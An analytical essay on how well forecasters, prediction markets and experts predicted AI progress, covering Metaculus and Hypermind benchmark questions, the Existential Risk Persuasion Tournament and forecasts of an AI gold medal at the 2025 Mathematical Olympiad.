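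If forecasts are unbiased and well calibrated, these percentiles should be spread evenly from 0 to 100. If they cluster near 100, progress was faster than forecasters expected. On some questions, such as those about how badly a language model predicts text, a lower number meant faster progress, so Prieto reversed their percentiles.

Across all the questions, the percentiles were spread evenly enough that Prieto found no evidence of bias. This result is weak because, with 69 questions, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would normally detect only a gap of about 16 percentage points or more between the observed and expected cumulative shares. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out.

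Forecasters' errors partly cancelled out, because they underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated computing power and the number of publications. They also slightly overestimated the economic indicators, but by too little to rule out chance. Errors on the benchmark questions differed significantly from those on the computing and publication questions (p < 0.01). Their difference from errors on the economic questions was less certain.

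This would be consistent with AI improving quickly on benchmarks while its wider effects lag behind. Prieto doubted that the questions could support such a broad conclusion. The supercomputers on one list mostly run physical simulations and have little to do with AI, and the number of papers published over six months may depend on conference deadlines. The largest errors in the computing forecasts came from a spike in graphics chip prices, probably caused by pandemic shortages and demand from cryptocurrency miners. The benchmark finding is more relevant to AI progress, but its p-value was calculated as if the questions were independent, when they are correlated.

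Forecasters were also overconfident. When they overestimated progress, the true value fell below their 10th percentile more often than between their 10th and 50th. For a calibrated crowd, four times as many results should fall between the 10th and 50th percentiles as below the 10th.

Prieto also cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions on Metaculus. It found the same overconfidence, but a slight bias in the opposite direction, towards expecting too much progress. Only two of 16 numeric questions resolved within the middle half of the forecast distribution, compared with about eight if the forecasts had been well calibrated. On 41 yes-or-no questions, the crowd's probabilities implied that about 17 of the developments would happen, but 11 did.

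Questions about dates are harder to score fairly because those whose events happen early resolve first, while the rest stay open and out of the sample. The 2021 analysis had 41 such questions, of which only seven had resolved, six of them earlier than the crowd expected. Given this bias, the early resolutions are weak evidence that the crowd underestimated AI progress. Across all 41 questions, the crowd had given five events at least a 75% chance of having happened by the time of the analysis, and only two had.

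*Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) shows that a few early resolutions can distort a record in this way. Of 2,018 resolved Metaculus questions, only 35 (1.7%) had resolved before a scheduled date that was still in the future, but they visibly changed the site's calibration curve.

### Were the yes-or-no forecasts "near chance"?

In March 2023 a critic noted that, according to Metaculus' track-record page, the community prediction had an average Brier score of 0.126 across all subjects but 0.237 in the "artificial intelligence" category. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25. The critic recalculated the score on 33 questions from that category and got 0.230.

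Metaculus (2023) replied that May with an analysis of all 152 of its resolved AI questions, drawn from four overlapping categories. Of these, 64 were yes-or-no questions and 88 asked for a number or a date. The community prediction scored 0.207 on the yes-or-no questions.

| Yes-or-no questions | Community prediction | Metaculus Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 0.126 | 0.120 |
| "Artificial intelligence" category | 0.237 | 0.168 |
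| All AI categories (64 questions) | 0.207 | 0.182 |

Metaculus argued that a score of 0.207 is compatible with good forecasting because some questions are harder than others. If the true chance of an event is p, even a perfect forecaster expects a Brier score of p(1 − p), which is worse than 0.207 whenever p is between about 30% and 70%. A calibrated forecaster will average 0.13 if they forecast 15% on every question, and 0.24 if the questions are so uncertain that they forecast 39% on each. These scores are nearly the same as the published averages for all subjects and for AI, respectively, so differences in the questions could explain the entire gap.

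The site also simulated the outcomes of the 64 events many times, assuming that each event had exactly the probability the community had given it. The community scored worse than 0.207 in nearly a quarter of the runs, even though its forecasts were perfectly calibrated under that assumption.

The forecasts may have been well calibrated, but calibration takes little skill. In the 2021 sample of 41 questions, the community's Brier score a quarter of the way through each question's life was 0.203 (lower is better). This was better than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time, but slightly worse than the 0.197 it would have scored by answering 30%, roughly the share of "Yes" outcomes on Metaculus' main feed.

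Question difficulty can't explain all of the simple median's 0.237 either, because the Metaculus Prediction scored 0.168 in the same category by combining forecasts from the same users differently. The samples are small, and the gap was narrower on the wider set (0.182 against 0.207), but the simple median seems to have lost some of the forecasters' knowledge. The result also favours weighting and extremizing for AI questions, though it can't show which of the two helped.

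Results on the site's numeric questions were more favourable. Metaculus scored these with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which treats a distribution as a series of yes-or-no forecasts, one for each possible threshold ("Will the value be below 40?", "Will it be below 41?"), and averages their Brier scores. The community prediction scored 0.096, compared with 0.172 for a flat forecast (lower is better). Chance would very rarely produce a gap that large (p < 0.1%). The Metaculus Prediction did slightly worse than the community, at 0.103.

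The conclusions "narrowly beats chance" and "robustly outperform", the latter Metaculus' own phrase, differ partly because the analyses used different scoring rules. Unlike the log score, CRPS limits how much one terrible forecast can hurt the overall result, and Metaculus researcher Peter Mühlbacher acknowledged that the crowd had been overconfident on its worst numeric AI questions. A flat forecast is also easy to beat, since anyone who has seen this year's benchmark score knows that next year's is not equally likely to fall anywhere in the allowed range. A simple extension of the past trend would be a better baseline, but neither analysis included one.

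Metaculus was judging its own record, but the evidence supports its more modest claim that its AI forecasts were informative, especially on numeric questions. The evidence doesn't show how much of the gap in performance between AI and other subjects came from differences in question difficulty. Another crowd's scores on the same questions would help answer this. Hypermind ran the tournament's questions in parallel, but neither analysis included its forecasts.

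### The Hypermind contest on MATH and MMLU

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, set up a separate contest on Hypermind. Forecasters predicted what the best scores on four benchmarks would be on June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025. Two of them, MATH and MMLU, became well known. MATH is a set of competition problems that Steinhardt's research group had released, and MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exams from school to professional level.

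Hypermind's forecasters earn money under a proper scoring rule. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool for all four years. With 60 to 70 participants, that came to about $20 per person for each question, which isn't much for careful work.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (video recognition) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
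| CIFAR-10 (images altered to fool the system) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. By 2022, AI had nearly reached the 52% on MATH that the crowd expected for 2025. Progress was slower than expected on only one benchmark, which measures robustness, or resistance to deliberate attempts to fool the model.

The 50.3% on MATH came from Minerva, a Google language model announced on June 30, 2022, the day the question resolved. The previous record was about 7%, so if Google had waited until July 1, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The forecasters' mistake was to put almost no probability on a jump, and that would have been a mistake whatever the date of the announcement.

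Low pay and a clumsy interface might explain some of this. On certain questions Hypermind limited how wide a distribution people could enter. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong records and an interest in AI, whose forecasts had no such limit. The 2022 MATH result was already at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026. Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a good general record, reports in his *Personal forecasting retrospective* that he finished 70th of 146 in Hypermind's AI contest for 2022 after missing badly on two questions, as the crowd had.

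Steinhardt had expected even less progress than the crowd and suspected that most machine-learning researchers would have done worse still. No researchers had registered forecasts that could test this, so in July 2022 Steinhardt published personal forecasts for the following year.

*AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) compares several forecasts with the best scores as of June 30, 2023, which were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. These scores fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of Steinhardt's own forecasts, respectively. The Metaculus community had expected slightly faster progress, and Steinhardt judged that it had done slightly better. Hypermind's crowd did well on MATH, but the MMLU score was far outside its forecast distribution.

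This comparison is nearly like-for-like because the questions were the same. Hypermind's forecasts closed about a month later, on August 14, which should have helped its forecasters. Steinhardt had also warned in July that Hypermind's MMLU median of 72.5% looked too low, since combining two existing models would already give about 74%. But the comparison covers only two questions, and GPT-4's arrival settled one of them. It is good evidence that Hypermind's crowd made a mistake about MMLU, but very weak evidence that Metaculus' users were better at AI forecasting in general.

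Steinhardt also ranked AI specialists above superforecasters, based on another tournament's forecasts for 2024, whose outcomes were not yet known. He had previously thought, from informal conversations, that experts did worse than generalist forecasters. The experts may have been more careful when making formal forecasts with some money at stake.

One participant in both the Hypermind contest and the other tournament commented that they had stayed out of the MMLU question because they knew GPT-4's score months before it was public. On questions about unreleased models, a few people may know the answer while everyone else is forecasting. If those people take part, their inside information can make the crowd look more skilful than it is.

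### Markets, and the record since 2023

Hypermind's contest was a prediction poll, and no prediction market seems to have covered the same questions at the time. So these early records can't show whether markets or polls forecast AI progress better.

Markets on benchmark scores came later and were often tiny. In early 2025, 15 people had answered Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024), and their median forecast was 65.7%. That implies slightly better than even odds of a score above 65%. Manifold's market of the same title had 14 traders and implied a 38% chance of such a score. With so few people on each platform, one or two forecasters could have produced the whole difference.

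The 2023 figures still seem to be the latest published analysis of Metaculus' accuracy on AI questions alone. Newer scores combine questions on different subjects. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a Brier score of 0.084 for the community prediction on its set of questions, against 0.161 for the best language model it tested. The 0.084 is far better than the 2023 figure of 0.207, but it doesn't show that Metaculus has improved on AI, because the questions are different.

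## Superforecasters and AI specialists in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament compared AI specialists with superforecasters as groups, which the Metaculus and Hypermind records don't do. The Forecasting Research Institute, the nonprofit behind ForecastBench, ran it from June to October 2022 and asked about threats to humanity from AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. Many of the questions were about distant dates, but some were about the next two years or so, including how well AI would do on three benchmarks. Superforecasters and specialists answered these over the same months and under the same rules, so their forecasts are more directly comparable than those in the earlier AI contests.

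### The participants and their incentives

The tournament had 169 participants, but the institute's posts give different breakdowns. One post, written with Rose Hadshar, lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, while another, written with Bridget Williams, has those numbers reversed. Williams' numbers must be right, because Hadshar's table of AI risk forecasts includes 88 superforecasters. The same table includes only 30 AI experts, and the remaining experts worked on other threats.

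*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the tournament's stages. Participants first forecast alone. The organisers then put superforecasters and experts in separate online groups. Later they merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, whose members debated again and submitted revised forecasts. Each team also wrote a shared page giving the strongest argument for its median forecast and the reasons someone might forecast higher or lower.

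The institute offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, payable after those dates, so participants had a direct financial reason to forecast near-term AI benchmarks accurately. Questions about 2050 and 2100 would take too long to resolve, so the institute used "reciprocal scoring", in which participants also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and the closest guesses scored best. Good written arguments could also win prizes.

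The persuasion part of the tournament mostly failed. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion neither side had materially changed the other's views. In the comments under Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, participants described slow, tiring work. One spent about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and often waited more than a week for feedback, by which time their memory of the details had faded. A commenter there put the dropout rates at 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts, so the experts who stayed to the end may have been unusually committed to the subject.

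### What the two groups expected from AI

In September 2025 the institute published accuracy results for the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved. (Other accounts mention 59 questions, so the 172 apparently counts each date and sub-question separately.) AI did better on all three benchmarks than either group had expected. Two of them, MATH and MMLU, were also in the Hypermind contest. The third, QuALITY, tests whether a system can answer questions about long passages of text. The table gives the probabilities reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

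| Benchmark | Superforecasters' probability for the outcome reached | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |

With a fourth question, about an AI gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, the averages were 9.7% for superforecasters and 24.6% for experts.

These percentages need some explanation, because nobody in the tournament typed "9.3%" into a box. On a question about a number, forecasters gave percentiles, such as a median and a range with a 5% chance of a result below it and a 5% chance of one above it. Joining the percentiles produces a curve, F(x), which is the probability that the result will be x or lower. The probability of a result at least as high as x is then

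P = 1 − F(x).

For example, suppose a forecaster's median for a benchmark score is 50 and their 95th percentile is 80, and AI reaches 70. That score is two-thirds of the way from 50 to 80, so linear interpolation puts it at the forecaster's 80th percentile, which means they gave a 20% chance to a score of 70 or more. The institute's summary gives no formula, but the natural reading is that its figures are probabilities of a score at least that high, since the probability of any exact score would be tiny.

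A well-calibrated forecaster would average 50% on this measure over many questions, so a higher percentage isn't always better. Someone who expected AI to improve far more than it did might have given 95% to each outcome, and would have been as wrong as someone who gave 5%. The experts did better because their figures were closer to 50%, and nearly 50% on QuALITY. Both groups were below 50% every time, so both had expected slower progress than occurred.

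The gap between 9.3% and 21.4% may also overstate how much the two groups disagreed. If both groups had bell-shaped forecasts for MATH with a standard deviation of 15 points, the superforecasters' median would have been only about 8 points below the experts'. The medians could even have been identical. If the result was 20 points above a shared median, a forecast with a standard deviation of 15 points would give a result that high a 9% chance, and one with a standard deviation of 25 points would give it 21%. The experts may therefore have expected faster progress or just been less certain, and the percentages alone don't show which.

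Other forecasts from the tournament give mixed evidence on this. Its original report, as quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), found "little or no separation" between the groups' 2030 forecasts for the same three benchmarks. But their median forecasts of spending on AI training in 2024 clearly differed, at $35 million for superforecasters and $60 million for experts of all kinds, according to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*. By mid-2023, a leak had already put the cost of training GPT-4 at $63 million.

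### Why the groups tied overall

Across all 38 questions, the gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. This doesn't contradict the AI results, because the overall score covered several subjects. The institute compared superforecasters with specialists in each subject, such as AI specialists on AI questions and climate specialists on climate questions.

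Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, and the climate specialists were more so than the superforecasters. The specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50. The actual price was $7.50. For machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, the specialists' median forecast was 0.60 million tonnes a year and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million. The machines captured 0.01 million. The AI specialists also expected their technology to advance quickly, but this helped their forecasts.

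The four benchmark questions also had little effect on an average over 38 questions. If the AI experts had led by half a standard deviation on those four and tied on the rest, their average lead would have been about 0.05 standard deviations. Many of the other questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, and good forecasters' scores barely differ on such questions. If one person gives such an event a 1% chance and another gives it 3%, their Brier scores are 0.0001 and 0.0009. The overall tie is therefore weak evidence that superforecasters are as good as AI specialists at forecasting AI.

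### Simple rules were hard to beat

The institute also scored two mechanical rules. The "no-change" rule predicts that a quantity will stay at its latest value, and the trend rule extends its recent path. Typical individual participants beat neither rule, but a sample of educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

On these questions, taking the median of participants' forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual forecasts, more than five times the gap between the most and least accurate groups. Even so, there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, and none that it beat the trend rule.

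This result is a useful warning because the published analyses of Metaculus' AI forecasts lacked a trend baseline. But it doesn't show that extending past trends in a straight line would have forecast AI well. The rules did well partly because so many of the questions involved rare events or slow-moving quantities. On the AI benchmarks, the no-change rule was bound to fail because scores rose.

The trend rule's success on a benchmark like MATH would have depended on which past results it used, and choosing them takes judgment about AI. Minerva, the Google model that had surprised the Hypermind crowd, set its record in the tournament's first month. A straight line through that record and the previous one would have passed 100% before the end of 2024, while a line through the older results would hardly have risen.

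Taking a group's median forecast improves on individual forecasts when some people guess too high and others too low, because their errors offset each other. But most people in both groups underestimated AI progress, so their medians underestimated it too.

### Why superforecasters missed by more

Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster in the tournament who was more worried about AI than most, gives one explanation in *The Extinction Tournament*. Many of the superforecasters he met suspected that recent progress in AI was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. Someone who followed the field through news headlines would have seen 75 years of exaggerated promises, with powerful AI always about 30 years away. Judging new promises by how often similar ones have come true is sensible, and it probably helped superforecasters on hydrogen and carbon capture, but it made them slow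 to notice that AI progress had sped up.

This account fits the numbers, but it comes from one participant who saw only a small part of the tournament. The experts were cautious about AI too. In *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, the superforecasters' forecasts imply that spending on AI training would grow by 6% to 11% a year and the experts' forecasts imply 6% to 20%, while the research group Epoch AI assumed 34% to 91%.

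A second explanation is that superforecasters knew too little about AI. McCluskey describes trying to persuade someone who thought it was a deep mystery how an AI could understand cause and effect. In 2023, before the benchmark questions had resolved, Hadshar also cautioned that there was limited evidence that superforecasters' accuracy extended to technical subjects such as AI. But ignorance of recent results can't be the whole explanation, because Minerva's score was public for four months before the forecasts closed.

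It also isn't clear how much more the experts knew than the superforecasters. The organisers selected the experts by publications and work history, and McCluskey noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many people in that movement worry about advanced AI. Perhaps the experts already expected AI to be important, and their forecasts benefited when it advanced quickly.

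Worry about AI seems a poor explanation for the experts' lead on benchmarks. Karger and colleagues found that the participants most concerned about AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. On 45 shorter-run indicators, they largely agreed with the least concerned participants. Some knowledge of how language models were improving, even short of real expertise, seems more likely to have helped.

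All of these explanations apply only if the difference between the groups is real. The experts came out ahead on all four questions. If the two groups were equally skilled and the questions were independent, one group or the other would still win all four one time in eight. But AI questions are correlated, and with a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, these four would carry about as much information as 1.6 independent ones.

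The Olympiad question has the same selection problem as Metaculus' date questions. Forecasters had to predict the year of the first gold medal, so the question could have resolved by 2025 only if the medal came early. This favoured whichever group expected faster progress. The other three benchmarks don't have this problem, and the experts led on all of them by a factor of two or more.

The tournament results give good reason not to assume that superforecasters' advantage in geopolitics carries over to AI. But they are too limited to support the claim in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that AI experts, including many safety advocates, have outperformed superforecasters at predicting the course of AI. About 30 specialists assigned a higher probability than superforecasters did to one burst of progress between 2022 and 2025, and a single burst can't show whether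 they would also do better in a period when AI progress fell short of expectations.

### Forecasts of AI's help with biology

The Forecasting Research Institute later compared specialists and superforecasters on a different AI question, how much language models might help someone cause an epidemic. Its *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) collected forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% reported experience in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

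In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI had gained certain abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory problems. Nobody can score these risk estimates yet, but participants also forecast when AI would reach such thresholds. In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had crossed a critical one early that year, although most experts had not expected it until 2030. The superforecasters had also underestimated progress. The experts knew biology and not necessarily AI, so their error is little evidence of how AI specialists would have done.

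In a follow-up, forecasters made the opposite mistake, overestimating how much language models would help people with laboratory tasks. They predicted the results of a randomised trial in which some participants had help from language models and others had only the internet. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that the median forecaster expected 12% of the internet-only group to succeed at three core tasks, and 7% did. For the group with AI, the median forecast was 27% and the actual figure was 5%. This time the superforecasters were more accurate than the specialists in biosecurity and virology.

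Prieto found a similar split between benchmarks and economic indicators in the Metaculus tournament. Written tests and laboratory tasks measure different things, and people who correctly expect rapid gains on the tests can still overestimate progress on the laboratory tasks. Superforecasters' doubts about new technology would explain why they did worse than specialists on the AI benchmarks and better on the laboratory trial. But the specialists were different people in each case, and the trial was a single experiment with mid-2025 models.

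## Forecasts of an AI gold medal at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

The tournament's Olympiad question is unusually useful because many other people forecast the same event. Traders, private bettors and two well-known writers on AI all gave odds on a gold-medal score by 2025, some more than three years ahead.

Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) sit two exams of four and a half hours, each with three seven-point problems. In 2025 a gold medal required 35 of the 42 points, and 67 of the 630 contestants won one, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). On July 19 OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had scored exactly 35. Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later. The Olympiad certified Google's result, while OpenAI hired former medallists to mark its model's proofs.

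### The Christiano–Yudkowsky bet

The earliest of these forecasts came out of an argument about whether AI would advance smoothly or in sudden jumps. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, leaned towards smooth progress. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could destroy humanity, expected more abrupt change. In November 2021 they looked for a question they disagreed on and whose answer they would know within a few years, and they settled on whether an AI would win gold at the Olympiad.

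Christiano published the final terms in February 2022. He gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the exam would win gold under the contest's time limits in at least one year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%, which Christiano treated as 16%.

Christiano had raised his estimate from a much lower starting point after looking at old exams and medal thresholds. He worried mainly that a narrow theorem-proving program would have a lucky year. Computers could already solve much of the geometry and some kinds of algebra almost mechanically, and in some years four solved problems out of six are enough for gold. He put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem at only 4%. This meant problem 6, or problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging).

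Christiano gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at the Olympiad by 2025, and none did. No AI solved problem 6 in 2025. DeepMind's system solved problem 6 in 2024, but Christiano's rule counted problem 3 as the hardest that year because problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. The system did not solve problem 3.

The two men bet credibility instead of money, and the log score determines how much. Measured in bits (logarithms to base 2), a gold medal gives Yudkowsky a lead of

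log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit,

while no gold medal gives Christiano a lead of

log₂(0.92 / 0.84) = 0.13 bits.

Someone who had trusted Yudkowsky and Christiano equally would give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano if an AI won gold, and Christiano 1.1 times as much weight as Yudkowsky if none did. The bet was a weak test on average. The expected evidence was 0.04 bits in Christiano's favor if the true chance of gold was 8%, and 0.05 bits in Yudkowsky's favor if it was 16%.

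Christiano soon dropped the doubling as advice to onlookers, since neither he nor Yudkowsky had studied the question carefully. Before the 2025 result, he also argued in a long comment on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that Yudkowsky had picked the claim he disagreed with most, and that a question chosen that way is likely to be about the other person's worst guess. Christiano attributed only part of the miss to this, and wrote that public progress in AI mathematics had also been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected.

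### The forecasts in order

The Manifold market on the bet opened in early 2022. One trader bet the price down from 58% to 40%, then complained that the money would be tied up for a long time. If one person could move the price that far, the 40% is weak evidence of what a crowd believed.

In the persuasion tournament later that year, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would win gold by the date one did, and domain experts gave 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Both groups had seen Minerva's jump in score on the MATH benchmark, which came after Christiano and Yudkowsky had made their forecasts. The experts' estimate was still close to Christiano's, and the superforecasters' was well below his.

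*I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes a wager made with Michael Vassar after GPT-4 came out in 2023, when expecting a gold medal was still a minority view. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed to settle any dispute. One commenter put the chance at 30–35%, but only for an AI that had never trained on old contest problems. Others thought this condition made no sense, because human contestants train on them too.

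In July 2024 DeepMind's systems scored 28 points, a silver-medal score just short of gold. Manifold's page links a leaked article about the result to a price rise of 20 percentage points, and the official announcement to a rise of 30. Around then a forecaster quoted the price as 69%, so the price before the news was between about 20% and 50%, depending on whether the 69% came after one rise or both.

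Metaculus opened its question about a publicly available language model about a week later. A quarter of the probability in the forecast fell before late June 2025, although no new Olympiad would take place by then. Either some forecasters thought an old exam would count, or they spread their probability smoothly over time even though the event mostly depends on a contest held every July.

In the autumn of 2024, Manifold traders offered to bet five-figure sums of play money at 70% and 72%. Early in 2025, as OpenAI's newer reasoning models arrived, traders noted a jump to 85%, and at least one order went through at 91%. The price later fell to 45%. By one trader's account, the odds were still 50% a week before OpenAI's announcement and then dropped to about 26%. After the announcement, the price jumped to 93%.

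The table gives the Brier score that each forecast earned.

| Date | Source | Chance of gold | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | Christiano | 8% | 0.85 |
| Early 2022 | Yudkowsky | 16% | 0.71 |
| Early 2022 | Manifold, after the first trades | 40% | 0.36 |
| June–October 2022 | Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.95 |
| June–October 2022 | Domain experts | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| July 2024 | Manifold | 69% | 0.10 |
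| Early 2025 | Manifold | 85% | 0.02 |
| A week before the announcement | Manifold | 50% | 0.25 |
| Just before the announcement | Manifold | 26% | 0.55 |

The tournament's final forecasts should be compared with Manifold's price in October 2022, not with its later prices of 69% or 85%. Traders recorded no price for that month. The closest prices they recorded on either side were 40% early that year and a range of 20–50% just before the news of July 2024. Manifold would have scored worse than the domain experts only if its October price was below 8.6%, and worse than the superforecasters only if it was below 2.3%. A price that low is possible in a thinly traded market, but the recorded prices don't suggest one. Manifold therefore probably scored better than both groups, though we can't determine the margin from these prices.

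The questions also differed, because Manifold's traders had to guess whether Christiano or Yudkowsky would acknowledge a gold medal. That extra condition should, if anything, have lowered the Manifold price, so it doesn't explain why traders were more optimistic.

### Why traders lost confidence

The slide began after the US national olympiad in March 2025, on which leading language models scored below 5%. Its problems are much like the international ones. Traders on Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO)*, a separate contract with stricter rules, argued over how to reconcile this with the same models' high scores on other mathematics tests. One explanation was that those tests check only the final number, which a model can reach by a shortcut or a lucky mistake, while olympiad graders read the whole proof.

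Within weeks of these low scores, Gemini 2.5, a newer Google model, scored about 25%, and in May Google reported 49% for an unreleased version called Deep Think. Both were below the 83% needed for gold. Traders on Manifold pointed out that speed was another obstacle, because DeepMind's 2024 system had needed up to three days for some problems.

Traders also had to consider that nobody might try. One warned in 2024 that the attempt would be expensive and that DeepMind might not bother. As the 2025 contest passed without news of an entry, it seemed increasingly likely that nobody had tried, and the trader who reported the fall from 50% to 26% attributed it to the lack of news.

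The fall from even odds to 26% implies that traders took the lack of news as fairly strong evidence, about 2.8 times as likely if no AI had reached gold as if one had (0.74 / 0.26). But the Olympiad had asked the companies not to announce results until the students had celebrated, so between the exam and the closing ceremony, a company with a gold medal would have been about as quiet as one without. Traders may not have known about the request, though it was a natural one for a school contest to make.

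Besides the silence, forecasters had test results from public models. Researchers ran these models on the new problems, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, earned about 13 of the 42 points. This was a bad sign for AI only if the companies' private models weren't much better, but they were.

People inside OpenAI had been unsure too. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Alexander Wei, who led the Olympiad effort, recalls thinking in his first week at OpenAI that gold in 2025 was very unlikely. He had also underestimated AI progress as a doctoral student in 2021, when he predicted a score of 30% on MATH by July 2025, a level that Minerva passed in 2022.

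The core team had three people and spent about two months on the final push. Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* describes the project as a long bet. About two months before the contest, team member Noam Brown offered to bet a colleague that they would get gold. The colleague thought the chance was below one in three but didn't want to bet against the team. Sheryl Hsu, another member, remembers that the model still had to improve quite a bit. Wei, the third member, says the team felt it had a strong shot but wasn't certain.

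So two months out, inside knowledge wasn't worth all that much. These people knew about a promising new technique, and their views still ran from under a third to good enough to bet on. Manifold's prices that spring and summer fell in much the same range. (The staff were speaking after they had won, so their memories may be kinder to the doubters or to themselves than a written forecast would have been.)

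Inside knowledge became valuable once the model had taken the exam. The contest took place on July 15 and 16, according to Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*, and OpenAI announced its score on the 19th. For part of the time between, a few people knew the model had probably won gold, while outsiders could buy "Yes" on Manifold at 26%. A winning bet at that price would have returned almost four times the play money staked. One trader had earlier suspected another of having inside information on a Manifold contract, then priced at about 63%, but offered no proof.

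### What one result can tell about the forecasters

When an event happens, whoever gave it the highest probability gets the best score, however good or bad their reasoning. Someone who answered 99% to every question about AI progress would score better than every forecast in the table. All nine rows also share one outcome, so they amount to a single observation. Manifold's score went from 0.02 to 0.55 within about half a year, so a comparison with another source from 2025 could make it look excellent or poor depending on the week chosen.

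The result is moderate evidence in favor of the forecasters who gave gold a higher probability. The domain experts' probability was 3.7 times the superforecasters' (8.6% against 2.3%). If this were the only evidence and the two figures the only options, a reader who began undecided between them would now put about 79% on the experts' figure. The same calculation gives 67% for Yudkowsky's figure over Christiano's.

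Luck also played a large part. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. An Olympiad usually has two easy problems, two medium and two hard. The 2025 exam had five problems rated 25 or below, which had happened only once before since 2000. The sixth was rated 50, a level only two other problems had reached in that time. Both companies' models solved the five easier problems and missed the sixth. Their 35 points exactly met the gold threshold, so one flawed proof in each company's submission would have lowered both results to silver. The superforecasters' 2.3% would then have earned a Brier score of 0.0005, the best in the table.

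An exam with two hard problems wouldn't necessarily have kept the AI systems from gold, because the gold threshold falls when the students do worse. Harmonic, a smaller AI company, also solved the five easier problems, with a system that writes formal proofs for a computer to check. Three different systems solved those five problems but not the sixth, which suggests that the result reflected what AI could do that summer rather than one lucky run.

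Epoch AI argues that the medal reflected improved reliability more than new ability, since existing models had already solved problems of similar difficulty. On that view, even traders who followed the technology closely could have been unsure about the medal. They also had to guess how hard the problems would be, whether a company would take part, and whether its model could write five complete proofs with one submission for each.

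### How wording decided the payouts

Manifold's contract on the bet would resolve "Yes" if either Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. Christiano had written about an AI built before the exam, while Yudkowsky had written about the technical capability existing by the end of 2025. The difference mattered because olympiad solutions appear online within a day or so. A model released in November might have learned the answers in training, even if its makers sincerely believed that it hadn't.

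Traders argued for months about what would count as a fair test. One wrote on Manifold that nobody could be more than 80% confident about a market that depended on two people's opinion of whether a test was fair. Yudkowsky replied to another trader there that he expected he and Christiano would work out how the debate had settled. Christiano eventually posted detailed criteria. They allowed no partial credit, and the company couldn't adjust its system after seeing the problems or report the best of a hundred attempts. He added that he would have said 10% instead of 8% if the AI had until the end of 2025 to attempt that year's exam.

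The site's staff had doubts too, and in December 2024 they cancelled a cash-prize version of the market because they decided its criteria weren't good enough. OpenAI announced its result three days after the exam and said that the model had kept to the contest's time limits, so the disputed cases never came up. The play-money contract resolved "Yes".

Other contracts on the same exam resolved the opposite way. Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) resolved "No" on July 29 because the winning models were experimental and the public couldn't use them. It may have come close to resolving "Yes." Epoch AI mentions a UCLA professor who reported getting a gold-level score with the public Gemini 2.5 Pro by running it inside a program that managed its attempts, with no extra training.

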